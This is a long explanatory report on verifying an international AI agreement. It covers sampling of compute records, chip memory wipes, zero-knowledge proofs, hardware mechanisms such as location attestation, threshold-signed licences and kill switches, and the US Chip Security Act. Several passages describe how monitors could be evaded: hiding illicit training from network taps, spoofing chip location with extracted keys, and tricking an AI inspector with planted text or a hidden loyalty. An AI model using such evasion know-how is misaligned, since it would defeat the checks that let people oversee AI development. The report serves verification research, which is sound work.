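No verifier could afford to rerun everything, but it doesn't have to. Suppose that a fraction *f* of a site's records come from illicit work. A randomly chosen record is innocent with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance that *n* randomly chosen records are all innocent is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of catching at least one illicit record is therefore

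*P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.*

If one record in a thousand is illicit (*f* = 0.1 per cent) and the verifier checks 3,000, the chance of detection is about 95 per cent. The total number of records hardly matters, just as an opinion poll of a few thousand people works about as well in a large country as in a small one.

The last column of the table assumes that one check in 100,000 wrongly reports a problem and that the verifier makes this many checks every day.

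| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are illicit | Chance of detection if 0.1% are illicit | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 0.4 |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 1 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 4 |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 11 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | over 99.9% | 37 |

At 3,000 checks a day, each site would produce about 11 false alarms a year, and 100 sites about 1,100. More checks catch more cheating but also produce more false alarms. A second round of sampling helps to tell them apart. If the first alarm came from a random fault, another 3,000 checks would produce an average of 0.03 alarms, but if one record in a thousand was illicit, they would produce about three. The second round would not distinguish a persistent software error from cheating, or a single deliberate breach from a random fault, so the two sides would still need an agreed way to investigate.

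A verifier can find much smaller violations by checking for longer. If only one record in 100,000 is illicit, a day's 3,000 checks have a 3 per cent chance of finding one, but 100 days of checks have a 95 per cent chance. The risk depends on how much the cheat can achieve in the meantime. Suppose that a site uses 200 of its 200,000 H100s for illicit training, which produces 0.1 per cent of its records. The verifier would need 1,000 checks on average to find an illicit record, which would take eight hours. In that time, 200 chips could perform about 6 × 10²¹ operations, less than the 10²² at which MIRI's draft treaty would start to require approval.

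This result depends on two assumptions. One is that the check always recognises an illicit record. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of detection with 3,000 checks falls from 95 to 78 per cent. Missing half may be realistic for a ban on certain uses, which requires judgement, but less so for a list of approved models.

The other assumption is that a workload's share of the records matches its share of the computing. Chips training a model exchange most of their data with one another, so a training run inside the monitored group might send very little past the tap. It could use a tenth of the chips and produce far less than a tenth of the records. The verifier would have to compare the recorded work with what the hardware could have done and ask about any chips that seemed idle.

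### When the prize is too big

Sampling suits a particular kind of cheat, which cryptographers call a covert adversary. A covert adversary breaks the rules only if it expects to escape notice. Unlike a defender who has to stop every attack, a verifier facing a covert adversary only has to catch it once. Cankaya adopts a simple condition for deterrence:

*probability of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.*

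Suppose that a violator who was caught would lose 10 units through sanctions and reduced trade, and that a secret training run would be worth 5. With a 95 per cent chance of detection, the expected loss is 9.5, so cheating isn't worthwhile. But if being first to build superintelligence is worth 1,000, no verifier can deter cheating, because even certain detection would raise the expected loss only to 10.

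The condition assumes that the violator keeps the prize even if someone catches it. If the other states can stop the project as soon as they discover it, the violator gains only when it escapes detection, and the condition becomes

*P × cost of being caught > (1 − P) × gain from cheating.*

With the same cost of 10 and gain of 1,000, cheating now stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection is above 99 per cent. If one record in a thousand is illicit, that takes about 4,600 checks, only about half more than before. Better sampling can therefore deter cheating even when the gain is enormous, but the extra checks make almost no difference unless the evidence arrives before the cheat secures that gain and the other states are willing to act on it.

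Fixed estimates of what a government gains or loses by cheating also leave out how its leaders might think. A leader who believes a rival is about to win may see cheating as a way to avoid losing everything. The rival's compliance then matters as much as the leader's own chance of being caught, which is a reason for both sides to accept the same checks.

### Work that never reaches a tap

Random sampling can find only what the taps have recorded. An undeclared site has no taps, so checking records from other sites, however many, would not reveal what happens there. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* does not cover undeclared chips. It also does not address whether the declared work is compliant, which has to be determined in the isolated room.

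Chips inside a declared site could also do hidden work if their results could leave by some route other than the monitored cables. Cankaya proposes shielding, filters and electronic noise to keep any physical leak below thousands of bits per second, because reducing it to zero would be much harder. At 1,000 bits a second, sending out a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 250 years, but sending a page of text would take less than half a minute. This limit would therefore stop someone moving a finished model out, but it is far too weak to protect the secret of how a company trained it.

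Another safeguard is to wipe the chips' memory periodically, so that nobody can build up a hidden model over many days. The verifier must confirm the wipe without trusting the prover's machines. Amodo Design, an engineering company that works on verification, has started to test a method for this. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey on the company's blog, describes the results.

The prover's machine has to fill its memory with values that it calculates from a starting number supplied by the verifier. Each value depends on earlier ones, so recalculating a missing value takes many steps. The verifier then asks for values from random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. Amodo's engineers allowed a thousandth of a second, in which their main processor could perform about 41,000 steps, and arranged the values so that recalculating a missing one would take at least 65,536. A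 machine that answers in time must therefore have kept the values, which leaves no room in memory for anything else.

The engineers first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and wiped more than 1,900 megabytes of its 2 gigabytes of working memory. They then ran tests on a server with Nvidia's H200 chips. From these they estimated that wiping the working memory of a tray in Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Wiping its disks too could take more than 24 hours, because disks slow down badly during continuous writing. Wiping a one-terabyte disk took about an hour and 35 minutes.

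Neither GB200 figure is a direct measurement. samdorey also corrects an earlier version of the results, which had left out part of the security requirement, and had yet to calculate how long the questioning would take. But the estimates show what might be practical. A 43-minute wipe would take up about 3 per cent of a machine's time if done every day, and about 0.4 per cent if done every week. A 24-hour wipe every week would take up 14 per cent, which no commercial operator would accept willingly. Amodo is considering data centres that keep the disks separate from the computing trays. The engineers also have to find a way to wipe network switches, which have their own memory.

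### Proofs without the isolated room

The isolated room is necessary because somebody has to see the data to check it. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that need, because this cryptographic method lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement might be that running the approved model on a query the operator keeps secret gives an answer with a particular hash. Software turns each step of the calculation into mathematical constraints, and the operator produces a certificate that would be practically impossible to make if the constraints didn't hold. The verifier can check the certificate on its own computer, in its own country.

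The method takes a lot of computation. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens, or fragments of words, correctly. At that speed, one chip produces about 108 proofs a day. Proving every answer would be impractical, but proving a random sample takes much less computation. A verifier that wanted 3,000 proofs a day would need about 28 chips, at a site that might have 200,000.

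Leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. The computation needed for zkLLM's proofs grew roughly with the square root of model size, so a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips. That would be 280 chips, still only 0.14 per cent of the site. But this estimate extends a trend from fairly small models a hundredfold, and many requests now involve far more than 2,048 tokens.

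Zero-knowledge proofs also face technical obstacles. They work with whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions, so a proof would have to reproduce the rounding exactly or tolerate small differences. Nobody has yet shown how to reproduce the rounding exactly and efficiently for a large model. Standard proof systems hide the numbers inside a model but publish its structure, which a company may also want to keep secret. Researchers have hidden the structure too, but for a type of network used mainly to recognise images.

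A proof also covers only the statement the operator has to prove. Showing that an answer came from an approved model is fairly simple, but to show that the answer didn't help someone commit fraud, the proof would also have to cover a second program that can recognise fraud. The verifier would still need taps to lock in the record in advance and guards to protect the taps. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup that might replace the isolated room when they are ready.

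### Auditing the computing accounts

A less intrusive approach would be to audit how much computing a site does without inspecting the content. The site would declare how many chip-hours it had spent on each kind of work, and an auditor would compare the total with the number of chips, the electricity used and the amount of output. Cankaya proposes supplementing the taps with a similar check, which would simulate the hardware to test whether the declared work could account for the memory and processing power used.

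How useful these accounts are depends on their margin of error. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes plans for a device that would estimate the amount of computing from power use, with a target error of no more than 10 per cent on H100 chips. At a site with 100,000 H100s, an error of 10 per cent equals the work of 10,000 chips, which could complete one of the largest training runs of 2024 within weeks. The account could therefore miss the kind of project that an agreement was meant to stop.

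Averaging over 30 days would reduce an error that varies randomly from day to day from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. But averaging doesn't correct an instrument that always reads a little low, and an operator who knew about the error could exploit it. Operators also have some control over how much power a given job draws, so power readings are weaker evidence when the operator is dishonest.

Accounts are more promising for rules that leave a wide margin. Kokotajlo's proposed 80–20 split between serving customers and research could tolerate errors of a few per cent. A company that used 50 per cent for research would stand out. But an auditor would still have to check that work listed as customer service was not research, and would need either some of the content or a reliable sign that distinguishes the two. The accounts would also show a rival how quickly a company was expanding its research,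 the kind of leak that worries Daley.

### An inspector that reads everything and gives one answer

Some rules governments might want can't be turned into a calculation. For instance, deciding whether an answer helped someone run a propaganda campaign takes judgement. A human inspector would have to read the answer to decide. An AI system could read it instead, report a single word and then be erased.

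Researchers have tried parts of this. *Agentic Witnessing*, which Cankaya discusses, describes an AI auditor that reads private files and can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Hausenloy and Li used Anthropic's Claude to judge from power, memory and temperature readings whether chips were training a model or running one. Anthropic's Clio system analyses how customers use Claude and gives its staff only general summaries. Anthropic has chosen not to connect Clio to automatic enforcement.

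A one-word answer gives away very little, but the verifier might ask many questions. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility from a million. If the Americans could ask anything about a Chinese company's files, they could gradually work out how it trained its models. The two sides would therefore have to agree on which questions the verifier could ask, how often, and what form the answers would take.

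The two governments would also have to agree on a model to act as inspector. The isolated room relies on several computers from different sources reaching the same answer, which works well for arithmetic. If the United States used an American model and China a Chinese one, the models would disagree about some unclear cases even if both were honest, and each disagreement would stop the release and start an investigation. If all the computers ran the same model, they would agree but share its mistakes, and someone who had hidden a secret loyalty in that model would control every inspector. Since present techniques for examining AI systems can't prove much to another party, neither government could be sure that the other's model was honest.

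The two sides could train an AI inspector together on data that both had checked. This would make sabotage harder, but the inspector could still make mistakes or be tricked by text that an operator had planted in the files. Cankaya says AI inspectors would also need a low rate of false alarms. If an inspector raised a false alarm once in every 1,000 checks, 3,000 checks a day would produce about 1,100 false alarms a year at a single site, compared with 11 in the earlier example.

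For that reason, an AI inspector seems better suited to choosing which records to examine more closely than to deciding whether a country has broken an agreement. Rules that can be checked without judgement, such as a list of approved models, wouldn't need an AI inspector.

### What engineers have built so far

Many of the parts exist, mostly for other purposes. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its trading network. Telephone companies use taps for lawful interception. Researchers have used a programmable switch to build a network device that removes hidden messages from traffic. An agreement between rivals would probably need a version with its functions fixed in the hardware, and Cankaya says nobody has made one.

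Putting the parts together has gone more slowly. Amodo Design publishes a status report on verification by recomputation. According to Lucid Computing, the report finds significant progress on the algorithms but almost none on turning them into working systems. It grades the following as "not on track":

- security of the computers that rerun the work
- reporting of results to the verifier
- assurance that installers have fitted the taps correctly
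- physical security and audits.

The same report says that nobody has started red-teaming recomputation, or paying skilled people to attack it. Nearly all of Cankaya's design depends on the items in that list, so the sampling calculations describe how well a system would work if engineers solved problems on which they are behind schedule.

More people work in this field than used to. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. They covered methods including recomputation, zero-knowledge proofs and analog sensors.

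Lucid Computing, which develops verification products, plans what may be the most useful test. It will install its equipment on two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The institute will keep using the servers for its own work while its experts try to defeat the equipment. The experts will choose what to attack without showing Lucid their plans, and the two sides will agree before the tests begin on how to publish the results, including failures. The project is due to take 18 months.

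Unlike Cankaya's design, Lucid's equipment won't copy or keep the full traffic. This is better for privacy but leaves less evidence to recheck later. The equipment also relies partly on security functions inside the chips, which a rival government might not trust. It will test claims about where the chips are, which model they have loaded, and whether the work matches what the operator declared. Lucid also intends to develop recomputation for similar testing.

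The company acknowledges that this is not a system for a treaty. Lucid says that scaling up from 16 chips to 100,000 is an unsolved problem, and that the hardest part will be installing the devices and making sure they are in the right place. The experts at the institute will also have a limited time and budget, while a state could practise on its own copy of the equipment for years and use only the attacks that worked. Cankaya accepts this, but points out that a covert adversary can't risk a single failure, so its attack would have to get past every layer of the system at once, every time.

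## Who controls chips that report on or limit their own use?

Cankaya's design puts guards, cameras and taps around chips that neither side trusts. Other researchers would build the checks into the chips. A chip could report where it is or how much work it has done, and could slow down or stop if its owner broke a rule. This would need fewer inspectors, but if a chip follows signed instructions, whoever can sign them has power over the chip.

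In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save snapshots of the model they are training and record hashes of them. Inspectors could then sample some chips and check the records against the declared training. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a broader plan for "governable" chips. CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the features, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough.

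*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the proposals since then into 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Some, such as customs data and physical inspection, need no special chips. Ansari rates each mechanism as currently deployable, near-term, needing research and development, or speculative. The ratings are one engineer's reading of published work, and chipmakers may privately be further along. Even so, most of the mechanisms rated deployable today help a government regulate its own companies, while metering, proof of training and off-switches, which a treaty would need most, are among the least mature.

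### What the mechanisms do

**Location attestation** relies on a secret number, or private key, that the manufacturer puts into each chip. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed them. To check the chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a random number and times the signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is therefore no more than 750 kilometres away, which is consistent with its being in a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow reply proves little, because a busy network can delay the reply even when the chip is where it should be.

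Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Ansari cites an estimate that it would need a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the weak point is the private key. Someone who extracted it, or a manufacturer that kept copies of the keys, could set up an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to respond in place of a chip in Shanghai.

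**Usage metering** counts the operations that a chip performs. The H100 already has counters, but they are meant for finding faults, and Ansari thinks a determined cheat could tamper with them. The more secure designs have not been built. In one, by the researcher James Petrie, about 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip each hold an allowance that runs down as the chip works. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent. Ansari suspects 40,000 is too few for a block that also has to resist physical attack.

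Confidential computing relies on a **trusted execution environment**, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't look into. When an H100 starts up, it checks that its firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip) carries a valid signature, and it can then issue a signed report of what it has loaded. However, researchers have repeatedly broken similar environments in Intel's processors. Ansari reports that the versions on AI chips can't yet cover a job that runs on several chips at once, which rules out checking a whole training run.

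**Limits on linking chips** rely on the fact that chips training a large model together must exchange a great deal of data. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. One proposal would have limited chips' communication outside an approved group to less than one gigabyte a second. At one gigabyte a second, a group could send out about 250 million tokens a second, assuming four bytes each, far more than its users could read. Sending one byte for every parameter of a trillion-parameter model would take about 17 minutes, far too slow for ordinary training.

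But some newer training methods exchange data much less often. The chips training INTELLECT-1, for example, synchronised only every 38 minutes, so a 17-minute transfer might be tolerable. Ansari therefore doubts the long-term value of such limits, and considers versions built into chips speculative. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful, because limits on the cables outside the chips would need only small changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

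An **expiring licence** is a signed certificate that a chip needs to keep working at full speed. RAND researchers have described a version in which a chip without a valid licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock in a similar way. The chip can work offline between renewals, and the signer can slow it down by not renewing the licence.

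**Remote disablement** lets someone stop a chip by sending it an order or by setting a rule that stops it automatically, for example when it can't confirm its location. Some designs would also destroy tiny fuses inside the chip if anyone tried to open its enclosure, permanently disabling it.

| Mechanism | What it reveals | What it can force | Who holds the key | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
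| Location attestation | The chip's identity and rough position | Nothing | The chip, with the manufacturer vouching for it | Near-term in software |
| Usage metering | The number of operations | Nothing, unless the meter has a cap | The manufacturer, or whoever signs new allowances | Needs research |
| Trusted execution environment | Which program ran, and its agreed output | Very little | The manufacturer | Needs research |
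| Limits on linking chips | Almost nothing | A ceiling on the size of a cluster | Whoever approves the groups | Speculative in chips, near-term outside them |
| Expiring licence | That the owner asked for a renewal | A slowdown or a stop | Whoever signs licences | Needs research |
| Remote disablement | Almost nothing | A stop, perhaps a permanent one | Whoever can send the order | Needs research; politically speculative |

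### From evidence to force

Governments decide how to respond when a chip only reports. If chips licensed for Malaysia stop reporting, the United States can ask for an explanation, send an inspector or refuse the next shipment, and Malaysia can argue. But whoever holds the key to a chip that can be disabled can shut it down without persuading anyone, so the owner loses its computers before it can argue.

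The speed is also the best reason to want such a switch. An expiring licence can cut the response time to the few days left before the next renewal, while sanctions take much longer.

But a false alarm would then also do immediate damage. At the false-alarm rate assumed earlier for 1,000 sites, an automatic switch would shut down an innocent site about every ten days. A government would also have to accept that a foreign key holder could stop the computers of its hospitals, banks or army in a crisis. Coe and Vaynman's security requirement concerns what a rival might learn from access, but with a switch, a government must also worry about what the rival might do with that access. Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with its members' consent and cannot switch off their reactors.

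Reporting can also do harm, since even a rough location could help an enemy find a military data centre. And a chip that only reports its location now could be made to refuse to work later, if it accepts signed firmware updates, its circuits allow the change, and whoever signs the updates decides to make it.

### Five keys and a threshold of three

Requiring several governments to sign each operating licence would stop any one of them from issuing it alone. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues described a design called "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or FlexHEG. A second processor would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, monitor its instructions and data, and apply agreed rules. An operating licence would need approval from all, or a majority, of a defined set of governments. Each government would keep its own private key, and the second processor would store the matching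 public keys and count the valid signatures on a licence. It could require the same number of signatures for any change to its rules.

Suppose the United States, China, the European Union, India and Brazil each hold a key, and any three signatures are enough to issue a licence. No government can act alone, and the United States and China can't act together without a third. Any three can also block a licence by refusing to sign, because only two signatures are then left. Splitting the keys also protects against theft. If a spy has a 10 per cent chance of stealing each key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing at least three is under 1 per cent.

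Now suppose that the United States, the European Union and India turn against China and Brazil and sign licences only for their own chips. When the old licences run out, the Chinese and Brazilian chips slow drastically, and China and Brazil can't renew them with only two signatures. If three signatures are also enough to change the list of key holders, the coalition can replace China and Brazil with friendlier governments and make its control permanent, all without breaking any rules.

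The designers could make this harder by requiring all five signatures to change the list of holders. Petrie's design for security blocks permanently fixes the public keys in the circuits, so no coalition could expel anyone, but nobody could replace a stolen key either. A single licence could also cover every chip in the world, so that a coalition could cut off its rivals only by cutting off itself. Even then, a country with many older chips outside the scheme would have less to lose from a cutoff.

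Whether requiring more signatures is safer depends on what a chip does when no licence arrives. The last column of the table assumes that licences last a week and that each government independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing to sign in time.

| Signatures needed | Fewest governments that can stop chips that need a licence | Fewest governments that can stop chips that run until ordered off | How often licences would lapse by accident |
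|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | About once in 2,000 years |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 | About once in 20 years |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | Two or three times a year |

If chips need a licence that all five governments must sign, any one of them can stop the world's AI chips by not signing. If chips run until all five order them off, a violator among the five can veto its own punishment. A threshold of three avoids both problems, but it lets any three governments acting together control the chips. It also depends on the five governments deciding independently. If three are close allies, the other two have almost no protection.

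Much of this is still theory. Ansari rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative, because nobody has built a prototype, chosen the signatories or decided what should happen if a signatory fails to respond. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is technically feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. They also think fully automatic checking on the chip is unlikely to be feasible, partly because governments would see it as violating their sovereignty.

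### Beijing, Nvidia and the H20

A dispute in 2025 showed how easily a government can come to suspect a foreign chip. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The US government had blocked H20 sales in April and had just agreed to let them resume.

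The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was ready. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes the company's slogan summing up its policy: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

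Neither side could easily prove its case. Engineers could demonstrate a backdoor if they found one, but a company can't show that a chip with 80 billion transistors has none. The regulator may also have been motivated by China's wish for its companies to buy Chinese chips. But the lawmakers' calls were real. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and in July the White House had recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

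### The American chip-tracking bill

The Chip Security Act is mainly a response to smuggling. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm the remark.

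The bill was close to becoming law at the start of December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Congress still had to vote on the final package. The Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers in November but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

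*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga offered in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a timed signal of the kind described above, a periodic inspection, or a statement by an American company that it still has all its chips, so it need not be in the chip. This is the most detailed text available, and the final version may differ.

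Supporters and critics disagree about whether the bill could lead to a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says that it explicitly forbids one. Huizenga's wording is weaker. It says that nothing in the section should be read as directing the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, but it leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact, so it doesn't clearly prohibit a switch. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* had warned that the bill's planned follow-up studies could lead to mechanisms that check a chip's work or slow it down. Huizenga's version still orders yearly studies of possible enhancements.

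The Action Fund also says that companies would keep location data to themselves unless they found evidence of smuggling or tampering, but Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a campaigner who claims no legal expertise, wants the record to be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. Rehman also worries that "periodic" inspections would give smugglers time to hide chips, and that stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until four years after the law takes effect.

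On 30 November, without waiting for a law, Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips. *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) explains that a program with public code runs on the customer's servers, collects readings without changing anything, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Customers can use the results in audits by the US government. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or exactly how it will confirm locations.

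This is a modest system for catching smugglers, which reports on chips but does not disable them. It would be a poor basis for a treaty, because American officials would learn about chips in countries such as Malaysia while China would learn nothing about chips in the United States. Huizenga's text exempts chips inside the United States, where most of the world's advanced computing clusters are.

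### Neutral keys in American chips

Splitting the keys among five governments would not remove the dependence on American companies. Nvidia designs the chips and controls their firmware. If an American court or president ordered the company to sign an update that stopped the chips from checking how many governments had signed, the other four governments' keys might be worthless. Nvidia could also have secretly built a sixth key into the chips from the start. Governments have been deceived in this way before by Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines that the CIA secretly owned.

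Outside inspection is of limited help because a sabotaged chip is hard to detect. Petrie and colleagues recommend publishing open-source designs for the processor that applies the rules, so that every government could study the logic. This would expose a bad rule in the design, but it wouldn't show whether the factory had followed the design.

Ansari argues that remote disablement gives lopsided power to the few states that produce chips, above all the United States, and expects states that import chips to resist it. The mechanisms depend on that same dominance, because a government can require a feature in nearly all the world's AI chips only while a few companies that it can influence make them. Once China makes competitive chips, it can leave the feature out, which may make its chips more appealing to other countries. In one model that Ansari cites, export controls that are too strict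 can backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip industry.

Ansari estimates that governments will be able to use this leverage until sometime between about 2032 and 2036. On the CNAS timetable, if work started in 2026, the new chips would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034, so in the worse cases they would arrive after the leverage had gone.

Ansari does not think the protection has to be perfect. Companies trying to avoid licence fees would mostly attack the software, and criminal groups might use sudden voltage changes to make a chip skip a check. A state with a specialised laboratory could edit the circuits of individual chips, but editing thousands would be implausibly expensive. Ansari recommends hardware that shows evidence of tampering as the defence against states, which is roughly the standard in nuclear inspection. Tamper evidence is a reasonable goal against an owner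 who attacks its own chips, but it doesn't protect an owner against the manufacturer, which could build the same flaw into a whole production run.

### Attaching the device afterwards

Some of these problems are easier to solve if the device is outside the chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the FlexHEG approach in less than two years, and then fit it to existing chips. A secure processor beside the AI chip could compare the chip's memory with the declared work or control which other chips the AI chip can connect to. Governments would not have to wait four years for new chips to replace old ones, and the rules would also cover chips already sold.

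Using a separate device would also weaken the American monopoly, because many more countries can make a simple secure processor than can make an H100. China could build the device for chips on American soil, and the United States could build one for chips in China. Or the two might agree on a design, each make a share of the devices, and both pick samples to take apart. Like the external taps in Cankaya's design, the device wouldn't have to rely on the AI chip to behave as expected. If all the chip's connections ran through it, the device could block unauthorised orders from the manufacturer and unauthorised connections by the owner. It couldn't prevent a chip from failing on a date the manufacturer had programmed.

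An external device can limit a chip's use as well as report on it. If the chip's connections run through the device, whoever controls the device can cut them, so moving these functions out of the chip doesn't settle who should control them. Nobody has published a figure for how much performance the chip would lose if another processor had to handle all its traffic.

The owner also has physical possession of the machine and could remove the device. The enclosure would then have to destroy the chip or leave evidence of the intrusion. A government might find destruction hard to accept for computers it relies on. If the enclosure only records the intrusion, someone has to visit and look. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start tracking the location of chips now, without special hardware, by counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras to confirm that none leave. Inspectors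 and cameras cannot switch off anyone's computers, but the country being inspected has to let them in.

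## How much of the world's computing must be watched?

Inspections and cameras can cover only the chips a verifier knows about, and random sampling misses undeclared sites. Monitoring only large data centres would intrude on few people, and most AI chips are in such places today. This approach could still fail if too many chips went uncounted, or if AI progress let a few chips do work that once needed thousands.

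### What escapes the count

According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an article from the research institute Epoch AI, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were already running. Epoch AI also calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the total. A verifier that watched only those five companies would miss nearly 6 million H100-equivalents.

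Public information would not fill the gap. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists more than 500 large AI systems found in public sources and estimates that these are only 10 to 20 per cent of the systems that exist. The planners behind Plan A expect to track much more by using chipmakers' customer records. Kokotajlo puts the share at 99 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Alexander puts it at 98.5 per cent.

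If 1–1.5% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents were untracked, that would be 200,000 to 300,000. The upper figure is about the size of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis. If 200,000 H100s worked together without idling, they could perform 10²⁵ operations, Wasil and colleagues' rough figure for the largest training runs of 2024, in about 14 hours. In practice the untracked chips would probably have many owners, few of whom would be trying to build a dangerous AI. But the same percentage covers more chips as the world's stock grows. The stock tripled in 2025, and if it tripled again in 2026, the untracked part would be 600,000 to 900,000.

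The planners also modelled a deliberate attempt to hide chips, in which China starts diverting them a year before the deal. If the United States did its part competently, they think China could get between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent confidence interval) without leaving unambiguous evidence. Their median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 0.75 per cent of the 200 million they expect to exist at the start of 2029. The estimate does not allow for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

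The top of that range is 14 times the bottom. The planners say that members of their team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the plan, and that they remain substantially uncertain. They think a covert project would be much more worrying if the deal came after AI had begun to speed up its own development, because the violator would start with better AI.

### A fixed limit loosens every year

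Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues, whose draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, warn that by the time such an agreement took effect, models trained at the limit could be much more capable than models trained at that scale today. To hold capability constant, governments would have to keep lowering the limit:

*new limit = old limit ÷ (yearly improvement)ʸᵉᵃʳˢ.*

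If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, then after three years the limit is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times too high. If it falls sixfold each year, the limit is 216 times too high.

The threefold figure is close to the central estimate in a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which Scher and colleagues cite. The study compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of five to 14 months. The range is equivalent to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement a year. Sixfold is just outside it, but AI systems that help with research might push progress that high.

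The table applies these rates to 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities. Today, 16 H100s running at full speed would take two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, so the last column uses a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit, as a stand-in.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | How far too high a fixed limit is after three years | Time 16 H100s would then need to match today's 10²⁴ run | Years until 16 H100s, running for a year, could match today's 10²⁷ run |
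|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 6 times | 4 months | 13 |
| 3-fold | 27 times | 4 weeks | 7 |
| 6-fold | 216 times | 3 days | 4 |

These figures extrapolate a past trend, by about 2,000-fold in the last column. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to the abilities that governments would worry about. Sixteen chips also have too little memory to train a very large model efficiently. And many improvements may help only developers who already have a lot of compute. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A put the share of such improvements at about 90 per cent, without giving a source. If so, a small hidden project would benefit much less than the table implies. But even at the slowest rate, a limit set in 2027 would be badly out of date by 2030.

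### Training in pieces

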